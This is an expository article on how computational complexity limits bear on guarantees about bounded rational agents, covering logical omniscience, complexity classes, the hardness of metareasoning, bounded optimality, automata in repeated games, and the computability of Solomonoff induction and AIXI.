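# What computational complexity limits imply for guarantees about bounded rational agents

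## Bounded agents, guarantees and the cost of computing

A rational agent is a person, firm or machine that picks the action best suited to its goals, given what it knows. Most theorems about such agents assume an unbounded reasoner, which uses no resources to compute and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real agents have limited time, memory and data. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources needed to solve problems, helps determine which of these theorems still hold for a bounded agent, one whose limits are part of the model.

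### A bet on a digit of π

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The bettor has all the information needed, since the definition of π fixes every digit and a short program would print them in order, but running the program that far takes a lot of computing. In 2025 StorageReview, a website that tests data-centre hardware, computed π to 314 trillion decimal digits on a single server with 384 processor cores. The run took 110 days, up to 1.6 petabytes of disk space and 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost between $517 and $861 depending on the price per kilowatt-hour. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms the record. A formula from 1995 gives single binary digits without the earlier ones, but even with a formula of this kind, 1,734 computers used 1.2 million hours of processor time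 to reach the quadrillionth bit.

Suppose a bettor is offered $10 for naming the last of the 314 trillion decimal digits and cannot look it up. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit guarantees the $10 but costs at least $517 in electricity. The gain over guessing is nine tenths of the prize, so computing is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds roughly $574, at the lower electricity price and excluding the cost of the server. If the bet closes tonight, no prize justifies computing the digit, because the computation cannot finish in time.

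Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, has no room for this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. An agent ranks prospects, where a prospect is a list of consequences x₁, x₂ and so on with their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Three axioms constrain the ranking:

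- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R.
- The Archimedean axiom: if Q lies between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, mixing both with the same third prospect in the same proportion leaves the ranking as it was.

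An agent that satisfies all three axioms ranks prospects by V(P) = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), the probability-weighted average of some utility function u. The axioms do not represent the effort of computing this ranking.

The stronger idealization concerns the probabilities. If these are the agent's own degrees of belief, coherence requires the agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth, and to give a conclusion at least as much probability as the premise that entails it. If the digit is a 4, that follows from the definition of π, so a coherent agent is certain of it. The sensible bettor, who gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, is therefore incoherent. Somebody who knew the digit could pay this bettor ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 4, and would gain ninety cents without risk.

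Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that whoever knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Ian Hacking replied to Savage that the difficulty is entirely general and has little to do with π. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) repeats a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, because the product equals 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591 on request, although the two answers have the same content.

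The theorem is still true, but its premise fails for every physical agent, and it includes no estimate of how badly an agent with nearly coherent beliefs does. So a proof that a perfect maximizer of expected utility never accepts a sure loss is no evidence that a program with a one-second deadline will never accept one.

Savage suspected, but could not show, that a theory that took the effort of thinking into account would run into paradox. *Computational Limits*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates one source of trouble with an anytime algorithm, which can return its best answer so far whenever it has to stop. The answers improve with time, but each unit of delay reduces their value by a fixed amount, and the best plan is to compute for about 2.5 units and then act. After 4.3 units, the agent would have done better to act on its first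 guess immediately. But an agent seldom knows in advance how quickly its answers will improve or how much delay will reduce their value, and estimating this uses up some of the time it has to compute. Work on bounded optimality avoids this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions.

Other replies stay closer to the original theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician I. J. Good replaced doubt about a necessary truth with doubt about what an imaginary accomplice knows, which an agent can have without incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane kept omniscience as the ideal and measured how far an agent falls short of it. The statistician Peter Walley let an agent treat an event as possible until the agent works out that it is inconsistent with their information. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) models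 one mind as several sets of probabilities, each active in its own circumstances, so that "obvious" logical facts become available as attention shifts. Each proposal gives a principled account of the bettor's ignorance, but a different kind of theory is needed to determine how much the bettor loses through that ignorance and whether more computing would reduce it.

### The parts of a guarantee

From here on, a guarantee is a proved statement that an agent of a stated kind meets a stated standard, under stated assumptions and using a stated amount of computation. These five parts differ greatly between the expected-utility theorem and long multiplication, the school method that Aaronson uses as an example of an efficient procedure.

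| Part | Expected-utility theorem | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Anyone whose preferences satisfy the three axioms | Anyone who follows the steps without a slip |
| Standard of comparison | A ranking that agrees exactly with V | The exact product |
| Assumptions | The agent knows the probabilities and consequences | The input is two n-digit numbers |
| Resources | Not counted | About n² steps |
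| When it holds | At a single moment | After a finite number of steps, for every n |

A guarantee about an agent's performance can be weak because the standard of comparison is low. A common measure is regret, the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best option in a fixed comparison class. The class might contain ten policies, which are rules that map what the agent has observed so far to its next action. If all ten perform badly, an agent with zero regret can perform badly too.

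Proofs about learning often assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A theorem that needs this assumption gives no guarantee for an agent whose hypotheses leave out the true environment.

Resources include time, memory and data, and it matters who has to supply them. A computation may be easy for the agent but far beyond the judge, the weaker person or program that has to check the agent's answers or behaviour.

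Some guarantees bound the error explicitly at every finite time, and others hold only in the limit. An agent that gets its first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions wrong and every later one right satisfies a guarantee that its mistakes eventually stop. Researchers have built reasoners that learn to bet well on the digits of π, with guarantees that hold only in the limit.

### How running time grows

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the input size n. They call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. The table gives running times on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

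| Steps | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.4 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n¹⁰ | 2.8 hours | 3.1 years | 3,200 years |
| 1.1ⁿ | 7 nanoseconds | 0.1 microseconds | 14 microseconds |
| 2ⁿ | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |
| n! (all orderings of n items) | 77 years | 10⁴⁸ years | 3 × 10¹⁴¹ years |

Faster hardware helps little with the exponential rows. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs about 32 times as long if the algorithm takes n² steps, but only about ten units longer if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

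The rows for n¹⁰ and 1.1ⁿ show that the dividing line is a convention, because the polynomial is by far the slower of the two at these sizes. Aaronson accepts this but defends the line on other grounds. Polynomial time has mostly matched what people can run in practice. Whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time does not depend on details such as how many tapes a theoretical computer has. An efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure also stays efficient.

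That last property lets an agent chain simple abilities together without end, but the mathematician Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that this does not make the agent omniscient. He wrote down a few rules for which functions an agent can compute efficiently: addition and multiplication count, as do any composition of two efficient functions and a restricted kind of repetition. The smallest collection of functions that obeys these rules is exactly the set computable in polynomial time. An agent can therefore "know how" to do everything that follows from Cobham's rules and still have no fast way to factor numbers much larger than 1591.

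### Classes of problems

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, such as testing whether a number is prime.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that somebody can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The definition of NP does not guarantee short evidence that no such group exists.

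A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another. For example, suppose we want to know whether a map of 50 countries can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. For each country and colour, we introduce a true-or-false variable meaning "this country has this colour", which makes 150 variables. We require at least one true variable per country, and for each border and colour, we forbid both neighbours from having that colour. Some assignment of true and false meets all these conditions exactly when the map can be coloured. Finding such assignments is called satisfiability, so a fast procedure for satisfiability would also give a fast procedure for colouring maps. Equivalently, if map colouring has no fast procedure, neither does satisfiability.

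A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability, map colouring and the friendship problem are all NP-complete, so a polynomial-time procedure for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Another NP-complete problem, which goes back to a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel, is deciding whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Brute-force search is impractical for such problems because trying every string of even 1,000 bits would take longer than the stars will last.

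PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One PSPACE-complete problem involves a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, the first trying to make it true and the second false. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. A program can do this by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next. With n variables, it works through up to 2ⁿ lines but stores only one at a time.

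EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. Its standard example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the length of the game.

P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one of these classes is strictly larger than the one before it, but they have not proved which. A proof that a task is EXPTIME-hard therefore rules out a polynomial-time procedure, whereas a proof of NP-hardness does so only if P ≠ NP.

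Some problems cannot be solved by any computer, however long it runs. One is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D stops if H answers "never stops" and runs forever if H answers "stops", so H is wrong about D. Therefore no such H exists, the problem is undecidable, and even a computer with unlimited time is not an unbounded reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related result by Kelly and Schulte that the policy of disbelieving whatever contradicts the evidence is unworkable even for agents with unlimited computing resources, if they lack omniscience.

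The halting problem is nevertheless limit-computable, meaning that some procedure's answers eventually settle on the right value. The procedure starts with the answer "never stops", runs the program, and switches its answer if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct for every program. But someone who reads "never stops" after a trillion steps cannot tell whether that answer is final.

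### Worst case and average case

All these classes rank problems by worst-case hardness, the amount of computation needed for the hardest inputs of each size. Average-case hardness is the amount needed for typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and the two can differ for the same problem. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a program that tries only the factor 2 splits a randomly chosen large number about half the time. But factoring the product of two large random primes is difficult enough that much of the internet's cryptography has relied on it. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code protects nobody if its keys are hard to break only in rare cases.

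The difficulty of a problem also depends on the method used to solve it. A person can see at once, by counting, that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. The satisfiability programs that Aaronson discussed in 2011, given the same problem as a logical formula, tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Researchers in proof complexity have shown that large families of algorithms cannot avoid taking exponentially many steps on this problem. Their result leaves open whether some other algorithm could recognize the pattern immediately.

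A procedure that is fast in the worst case is fast on every input, which is the strongest guarantee of speed a user could want. A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case is a much weaker warning, because it shows only that every fast procedure fails on some inputs. An agent may never encounter those inputs, or it may encounter nothing else if an adversary chooses them.

### P versus NP in December 2026

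Whether P equals NP remains open as of December 2026, although two related conjectures have recently been settled. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers much like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, a bound that grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The best known circuits use about 2ⁿ operations.

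In the Computational Complexity post dated 3 December, Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and that he will not live to see a proof by man or machine. He argues that a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres also required ruling out all possible arrangements, and mathematicians eventually proved it. The reply weakens Fortnow's forecast about when a proof will come more than his account of why it is difficult.

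Fortnow's other observation, that the formal question and the practical one could have different answers, matters more for agents that have to act. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, or P might differ from NP while satisfiability solvers and neural networks still handle the cases people care about. Fortnow thinks the world is already close to the second situation. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he calls it "Optiland", where advances in AI and computing bring most of the benefits people had hoped for from P = NP while cryptographic codes stay unbroken.

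## Definitions of rationality that count the cost of thinking

Expected utility theory ranks actions but leaves out the work of finding the best one. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several standards that account for this work. They differ in what has to be chosen, from a good-enough action to an entire computer program.

### Satisficing and type II rationality

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people and firms with little time to deliberate often satisfice, meaning they take the first option that meets a preset aspiration level. A person who sells a house to the first bidder above $300,000 is satisficing. The rule takes little computation, and any option it accepts is at least as good as the aspiration level. But the search may never end if the level is too high, and if it is too low, the seller may miss a much better offer the next day. In *Provably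 Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian note that economists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but only for agents whose design was otherwise fixed. In their view, satisficing describes many real agents but doesn't give a general account of how to build a good one.

In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is maximizing expected utility as if deliberation had no cost, from type II rationality, which is maximizing expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. For example, a chess program chooses a move by examining positions that could arise later in the game. If each move has a time limit, a type II rational program would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it can find in that time.

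### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a rule for single steps of thought. The value of a step is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after it, minus the expected utility of the best action now, minus the utility lost to the delay. The agent keeps computing while some step has a positive value, and then acts.

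In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first has gold with probability 1/8, the second has silver with probability 1/2, and the third has copper with probability 1/2. Gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2 and an empty hole 0, while not digging is worth 1. If the robot must choose immediately, it should dig for silver, with an expected payoff of 1.5. It can also test a site before choosing. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times in 15. The last column assumes that each unit of time costs 0.1.

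| Test | Units of time | Expected payoff after the test | Gain over 1.5 | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Silver | 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Copper | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The robot should therefore start with the silver test. If each unit of time reduces the payoff by 0.2, all three values are negative, and the robot should dig for silver without testing. The same arithmetic applies if each "test" is a computation whose result the robot cannot predict.

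However, the formula needs probabilities for the results of computations, and these are as incoherent as the bettor's one tenth for each digit of π. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) quote Russell and Wefald acknowledging that their results have "only a heuristic basis" for this reason. Critch and Krueger add that nobody had yet found a satisfactory set of axioms for rational thinking under computational limits. The rule can still improve a program's decisions, but it comes without a proof that the agent does as well as its resources allow.

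### Deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes time. This is a form of metareasoning, which means reasoning about one's own reasoning. An agent could reason about how much metareasoning to do, but that would take time as well, and so on without end.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes this regress for planning problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. If a planner runs in polynomial time, optimal metareasoning about it does too. But metareasoning still takes too much time to ignore, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is another problem of the same kind.

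Looking only one step ahead takes less computation, but it can lead to the wrong first test. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot stands at a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so unless it is certain, it walks away and gets 0. If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" proves that the gap is a staircase. This test is worth 1/3 on average. Dropping an object and listening for it to land never identifies the gap by itself, so it is worth nothing as the only test. But if the robot has time for two tests, it does best to drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while plans that begin with the building test are still worth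 1/3.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three basic metareasoning problems are hard:

- Dividing a fixed amount of time between several anytime algorithms is NP-complete, even if the agent knows exactly how each algorithm's answers improve with time.
- Choosing which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if each option allows at most one test with two possible outcomes.
- Choosing a limited number of questions to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard in general. It remains NP-hard if the state determines the answer to every question.

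The proof for dividing time uses the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some subset of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most C. Each item of weight c and value v becomes an algorithm that achieves nothing in its first c steps, gains one point in each of the next v steps, and then stops improving. The agent has C + V steps and needs V points. Gaining those points takes V steps, which leaves at most C steps for starting algorithms up. A successful schedule therefore exists exactly when such a subset exists, and an agent that always scheduled its thinking optimally could solve every knapsack problem.

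This proof depends on the delay before each algorithm starts to improve. If every algorithm has diminishing returns from the start, the scheduling problem can be solved in polynomial time, although Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often have a setup phase. The proof also depends on very large numbers of steps. If an agent has only a few thousand steps to divide, a program can solve the problem quickly by building a table of the best result for each amount of time.

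All three results concern the worst case. They imply that, if P ≠ NP, no agent can always decide both quickly and optimally what to think about. Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard the results as an argument against metareasoning, and they suggest looking for approximate methods and special cases.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing whole programs. Their definition starts from a machine M, the set L_M of programs that M can run, and a set **E** of environments with probabilities p(E). In each environment, a program l running on M produces a history of events, including any delays while it computes. A utility function U scores the history. The value of the program is its average score:

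V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E)·U(history of l on M in E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program l_opt that has the highest value among all programs in L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over l in L_M

A perfectly rational agent maximizes over all functions from observations to actions, including functions that no program on its machine can compute in time. For example, on a computer that plays tournament chess with 8 megabytes of memory, a program that searches until it finds the perfect move would lose on time, because the search takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. The memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Since this number is finite, at least one program has the best expected score under tournament rules and is therefore bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program always exists in such a case, but knowing this doesn't tell us how to find it or how well it plays, and on a weak enough machine it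 could still lose most of its games.

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for an automated mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. The sorter has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a probability of choosing the right bin. If the time until the next letter is known, the best program runs the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If the time is random, running several procedures in sequence can be better, because the sorter can use the best answer available when the next letter arrives.

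For example, suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.3, a medium one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Chance of the right bin |
|---|---|
| Quick | 0.24 |
| Medium | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.28 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.30 |

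The best program finishes the quick procedure after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7. With probability 0.5, the next letter arrives between these times, and the program uses the quick procedure's answer, which has quality 0.3. With probability 0.3, the letter arrives after both, and the program uses the medium procedure's answer, which has quality 0.5. The chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. The gain from running both procedures depends on their qualities. In Russell and Subramanian's version, the quick procedure has quality 0.2, and the best sequence only matches the medium procedure alone.

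They also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network with the same computing power. The advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. Finding the optimal sequence from n procedures with a total running time of L takes on the order of n²L steps.

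The designer may have to learn the procedures and their qualities from data. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε_q compared with the bounded-optimal one. This guarantee holds with high probability after a finite number of training examples and does not assume realizability, but it requires that the letters keep coming from the same distribution.

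### Unknown deadlines

The exact best program can change with small changes in the hardware, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value of program l in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast as M. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n > n₀:

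V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

The program needs only a faster machine to match any rival in sufficiently complex environments. The definition sets no limit on the speedup k, so a program that needs a machine 10⁵⁰ times as fast would still qualify.

When an agent doesn't know its deadline, a constant of four can be enough. The agent runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in that order, and keeps the best answer. To match a program designed for a deadline of t seconds, it has to finish the first program in the series whose deadline is at least t. That deadline is less than 2t, and the earlier deadlines add up to less than 2t, so the whole run takes less than 4t seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes it before time t. For a deadline of 7 seconds, the programs need at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine and 3.75 seconds on the faster one.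 If the programs are only asymptotically optimal, their own constants multiply the factor of four.

The agent also needs a rule for when to stop thinking. The mail sorter stops when the next letter arrives. If instead each second of thinking lowers utility by a fixed amount, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, and the agent stops when its answer reaches that level, as in Simon's satisficing.

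### Leaving the optimization to the designer

A defender of bounded optimality can reply to the regress problem that the designer does the optimizing, before the agent starts work. This reply is convincing for the mail sorter, because the designer computes the best sequence once and the machine can then use it for millions of letters without metareasoning.

The reply is weaker for the chess computer, because no designer can test 2^(2²⁶) programs. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer make the same criticism in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) and propose learning agents that are easier to construct but behave sensibly only in the limit. Another option is to require low regret against a fixed class of policies.

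Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that the designer may run into paradoxes of self-reference. Suppose an agent can take $0.50 for certain or choose a box that contains $1 if the agent's program takes the certain money, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its program would know its own choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. Under bounded optimality, the designer should install a program that takes the certain money, because it earns $0.50 and a program that chooses the box earns nothing. But if the contents of the box depend on a prediction of the designer's reasoning, the designer faces the same paradox.

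Many recent AI agents also make plans that their designers did not specify. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that such agents continually decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on a decision. A designer can set a budget or a stopping rule, but the agent must still allocate resources within those limits while it runs.

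### Cooperation between players with limited memory

In some games, limited resources make cooperation possible where unbounded players would defect. Suppose two players play exactly 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better in the last round, whatever the other player does. Since nothing in round 99 can change that, defecting is better in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Unbounded players therefore defect in every round of every equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

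Now suppose that each player has to use a finite automaton, a machine that chooses its move according to its current state and changes state in response to the other player's move. Suppose also that both players use a two-state machine that cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player can do better against this machine only by defecting for the first time in round 100. That takes a machine with 100 states, because a machine that returned to an earlier state while the other player was still cooperating would repeat its earlier moves. A machine with at most 99 states has to defect earlier or not at all. Defecting earlier gains one point but loses at least two in the next round, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium when machines are limited to 99 states.

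The mathematician Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in 1985, which applies even to machines with enough states to count the rounds. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact statement. For any positive whole number k and any sufficiently long game of T rounds, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within 1/k of full cooperation. The players may choose their machines at random. If memory grows exponentially with the length of the game, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unbounded players. Even with small machines, defecting in every round remains an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it.

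Bounded agents can also cooperate by writing proofs about one another, even when their programs differ, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Oesterheld and colleagues' learning agents can settle into cooperation as well.

The result also depends on whether players face a fixed limit on memory or simply prefer to use less of it. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who maximize their average payoff and, among automata that earn the same payoff, prefer the one with the fewest states. This preference rules out cooperation in an infinitely repeated game, where unbounded players can sustain it. A state that exists only to punish defection is never used while both players cooperate, so each player has a reason to remove it.

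The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the idea of a penalty to computation in general. In their games, players choose programs, and the payoff can depend on the resources a program uses as well as on its moves. Such a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose that rock-paper-scissors has a larger penalty for choosing at random than for always playing the same move. Against any given opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and has a smaller penalty, so neither player would randomize. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching.

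## Universal Bayesian agents and the price of approximating them

One can also build a theory of bounded agents by starting from an ideal unbounded agent and working out how much computation it takes to approximate it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence that a computer could generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, which also chooses actions. No computer can run either of them exactly.

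### Solomonoff's prior

A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before it has seen any data. Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs, and shorter programs get more weight. Suppose a universal computer U, which can run any program, reads its program from a tape of fair coin flips. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output of U starts with x:

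M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output on U starts with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, counted up to the last bit that U reads before it has printed x. The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that the coin flips produce exactly this program, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and the others keep their relative weights.

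Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true probabilities are computable. Let μ be the source of the sequence and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states the bound:

Σ E[(M's probability for the next bit − the true probability)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant

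The sum runs over all time steps, so a finite total means that the differences shrink to zero. Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors on average in the first n steps, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most this many more:

2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(E · ln 2 · K(μ))

For example, suppose the shortest program for the binary digits of π has 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the program makes no errors, so Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 1,386 errors in the whole infinite sequence. If a noisy source has the same complexity, and even a predictor that knows its probabilities makes 10,000 errors, the bound allows Solomonoff's predictor 6,652 more. This regret bound holds at every finite time. It assumes only that some program computes the source's probabilities, which is a weak form of realizability. The choice of U matters little, because switching to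 another universal computer changes K(μ) by at most a constant.

### From prediction to action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k, it takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. Its hypotheses are programs q that read actions and print percepts. If the agent lives for m cycles, it chooses

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

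The last sum is the total weight of all programs q that print the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m. These programs fit both the actual past and one possible future. The bracket is the reward in that future. The alternating operations in front average over the possible percepts and pick the best action in each remaining cycle.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns a reward of 0.2 if the shorter program is right, going right earns 1 if the longer one is right, and either move earns nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.16 for going left and 0.20 for going right, so AIXI goes right even though the shorter program is more likely to be correct.

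Hutter called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he expected it to be universally optimal rather than proving it. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By construction, AIXI also has the highest average reward over all environments, weighted by its prior. This average is the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward signal with a utility function over whole histories. An optimal policy still exists if this function is continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utility.

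Solomonoff's error bound has no counterpart for agents. Suppose one of two doors leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, with nothing to indicate which is which. Whichever door the agent chooses, there is a simple environment in which that first choice forfeits all reward. A predictor that guesses wrong still sees the right answer and continues as before, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took and may be unable to go back.

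### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program computes AIXI's policy. If one did, somebody could write an environment that runs the program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first mismatch. AIXI would always match, receive no reward, and learn to expect almost none. But this environment is a program with a prior weight w above zero, and its weight never falls because its predictions are always correct. AIXI's expected reward from a mismatch is therefore at least w. Once its expected reward from matching drops below w, AIXI has to choose a different action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

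Incomputable functions differ in how far they are from computable. On the scale that Leike and Hutter use, level 1 contains the computable functions and level 2 the limit-computable ones. Level 3 contains the functions that are limit-computable for a machine that can look up answers to the halting problem, and level 4 requires a stronger lookup. Solomonoff's predictions are at level 2. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at level 2 too, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate functions at higher levels. The table gives a sufficient level for each agent.

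| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

Under the original definition, for some choices of U, neither AIXI nor any policy within a small enough ε of it can be computed, even in the limit.

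Ties between actions account for the difference between the two columns. A program can approximate the value of each action more and more closely. This eventually distinguishes values such as 0.7 and 0.6, but no amount of computing can confirm that two values are equal. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can choose without determining whether there is a tie.

The other difficulty is that some programs stop printing percepts, as if the world had ended. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that last forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received, so the agent chooses the first. The agent also no longer has to determine which futures last forever,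 and this lowers it by one level.

The resulting agent is limit-computable and comes within any chosen ε of the highest expected reward, but there is no bound on how long the approximation must run before its answer is good enough.

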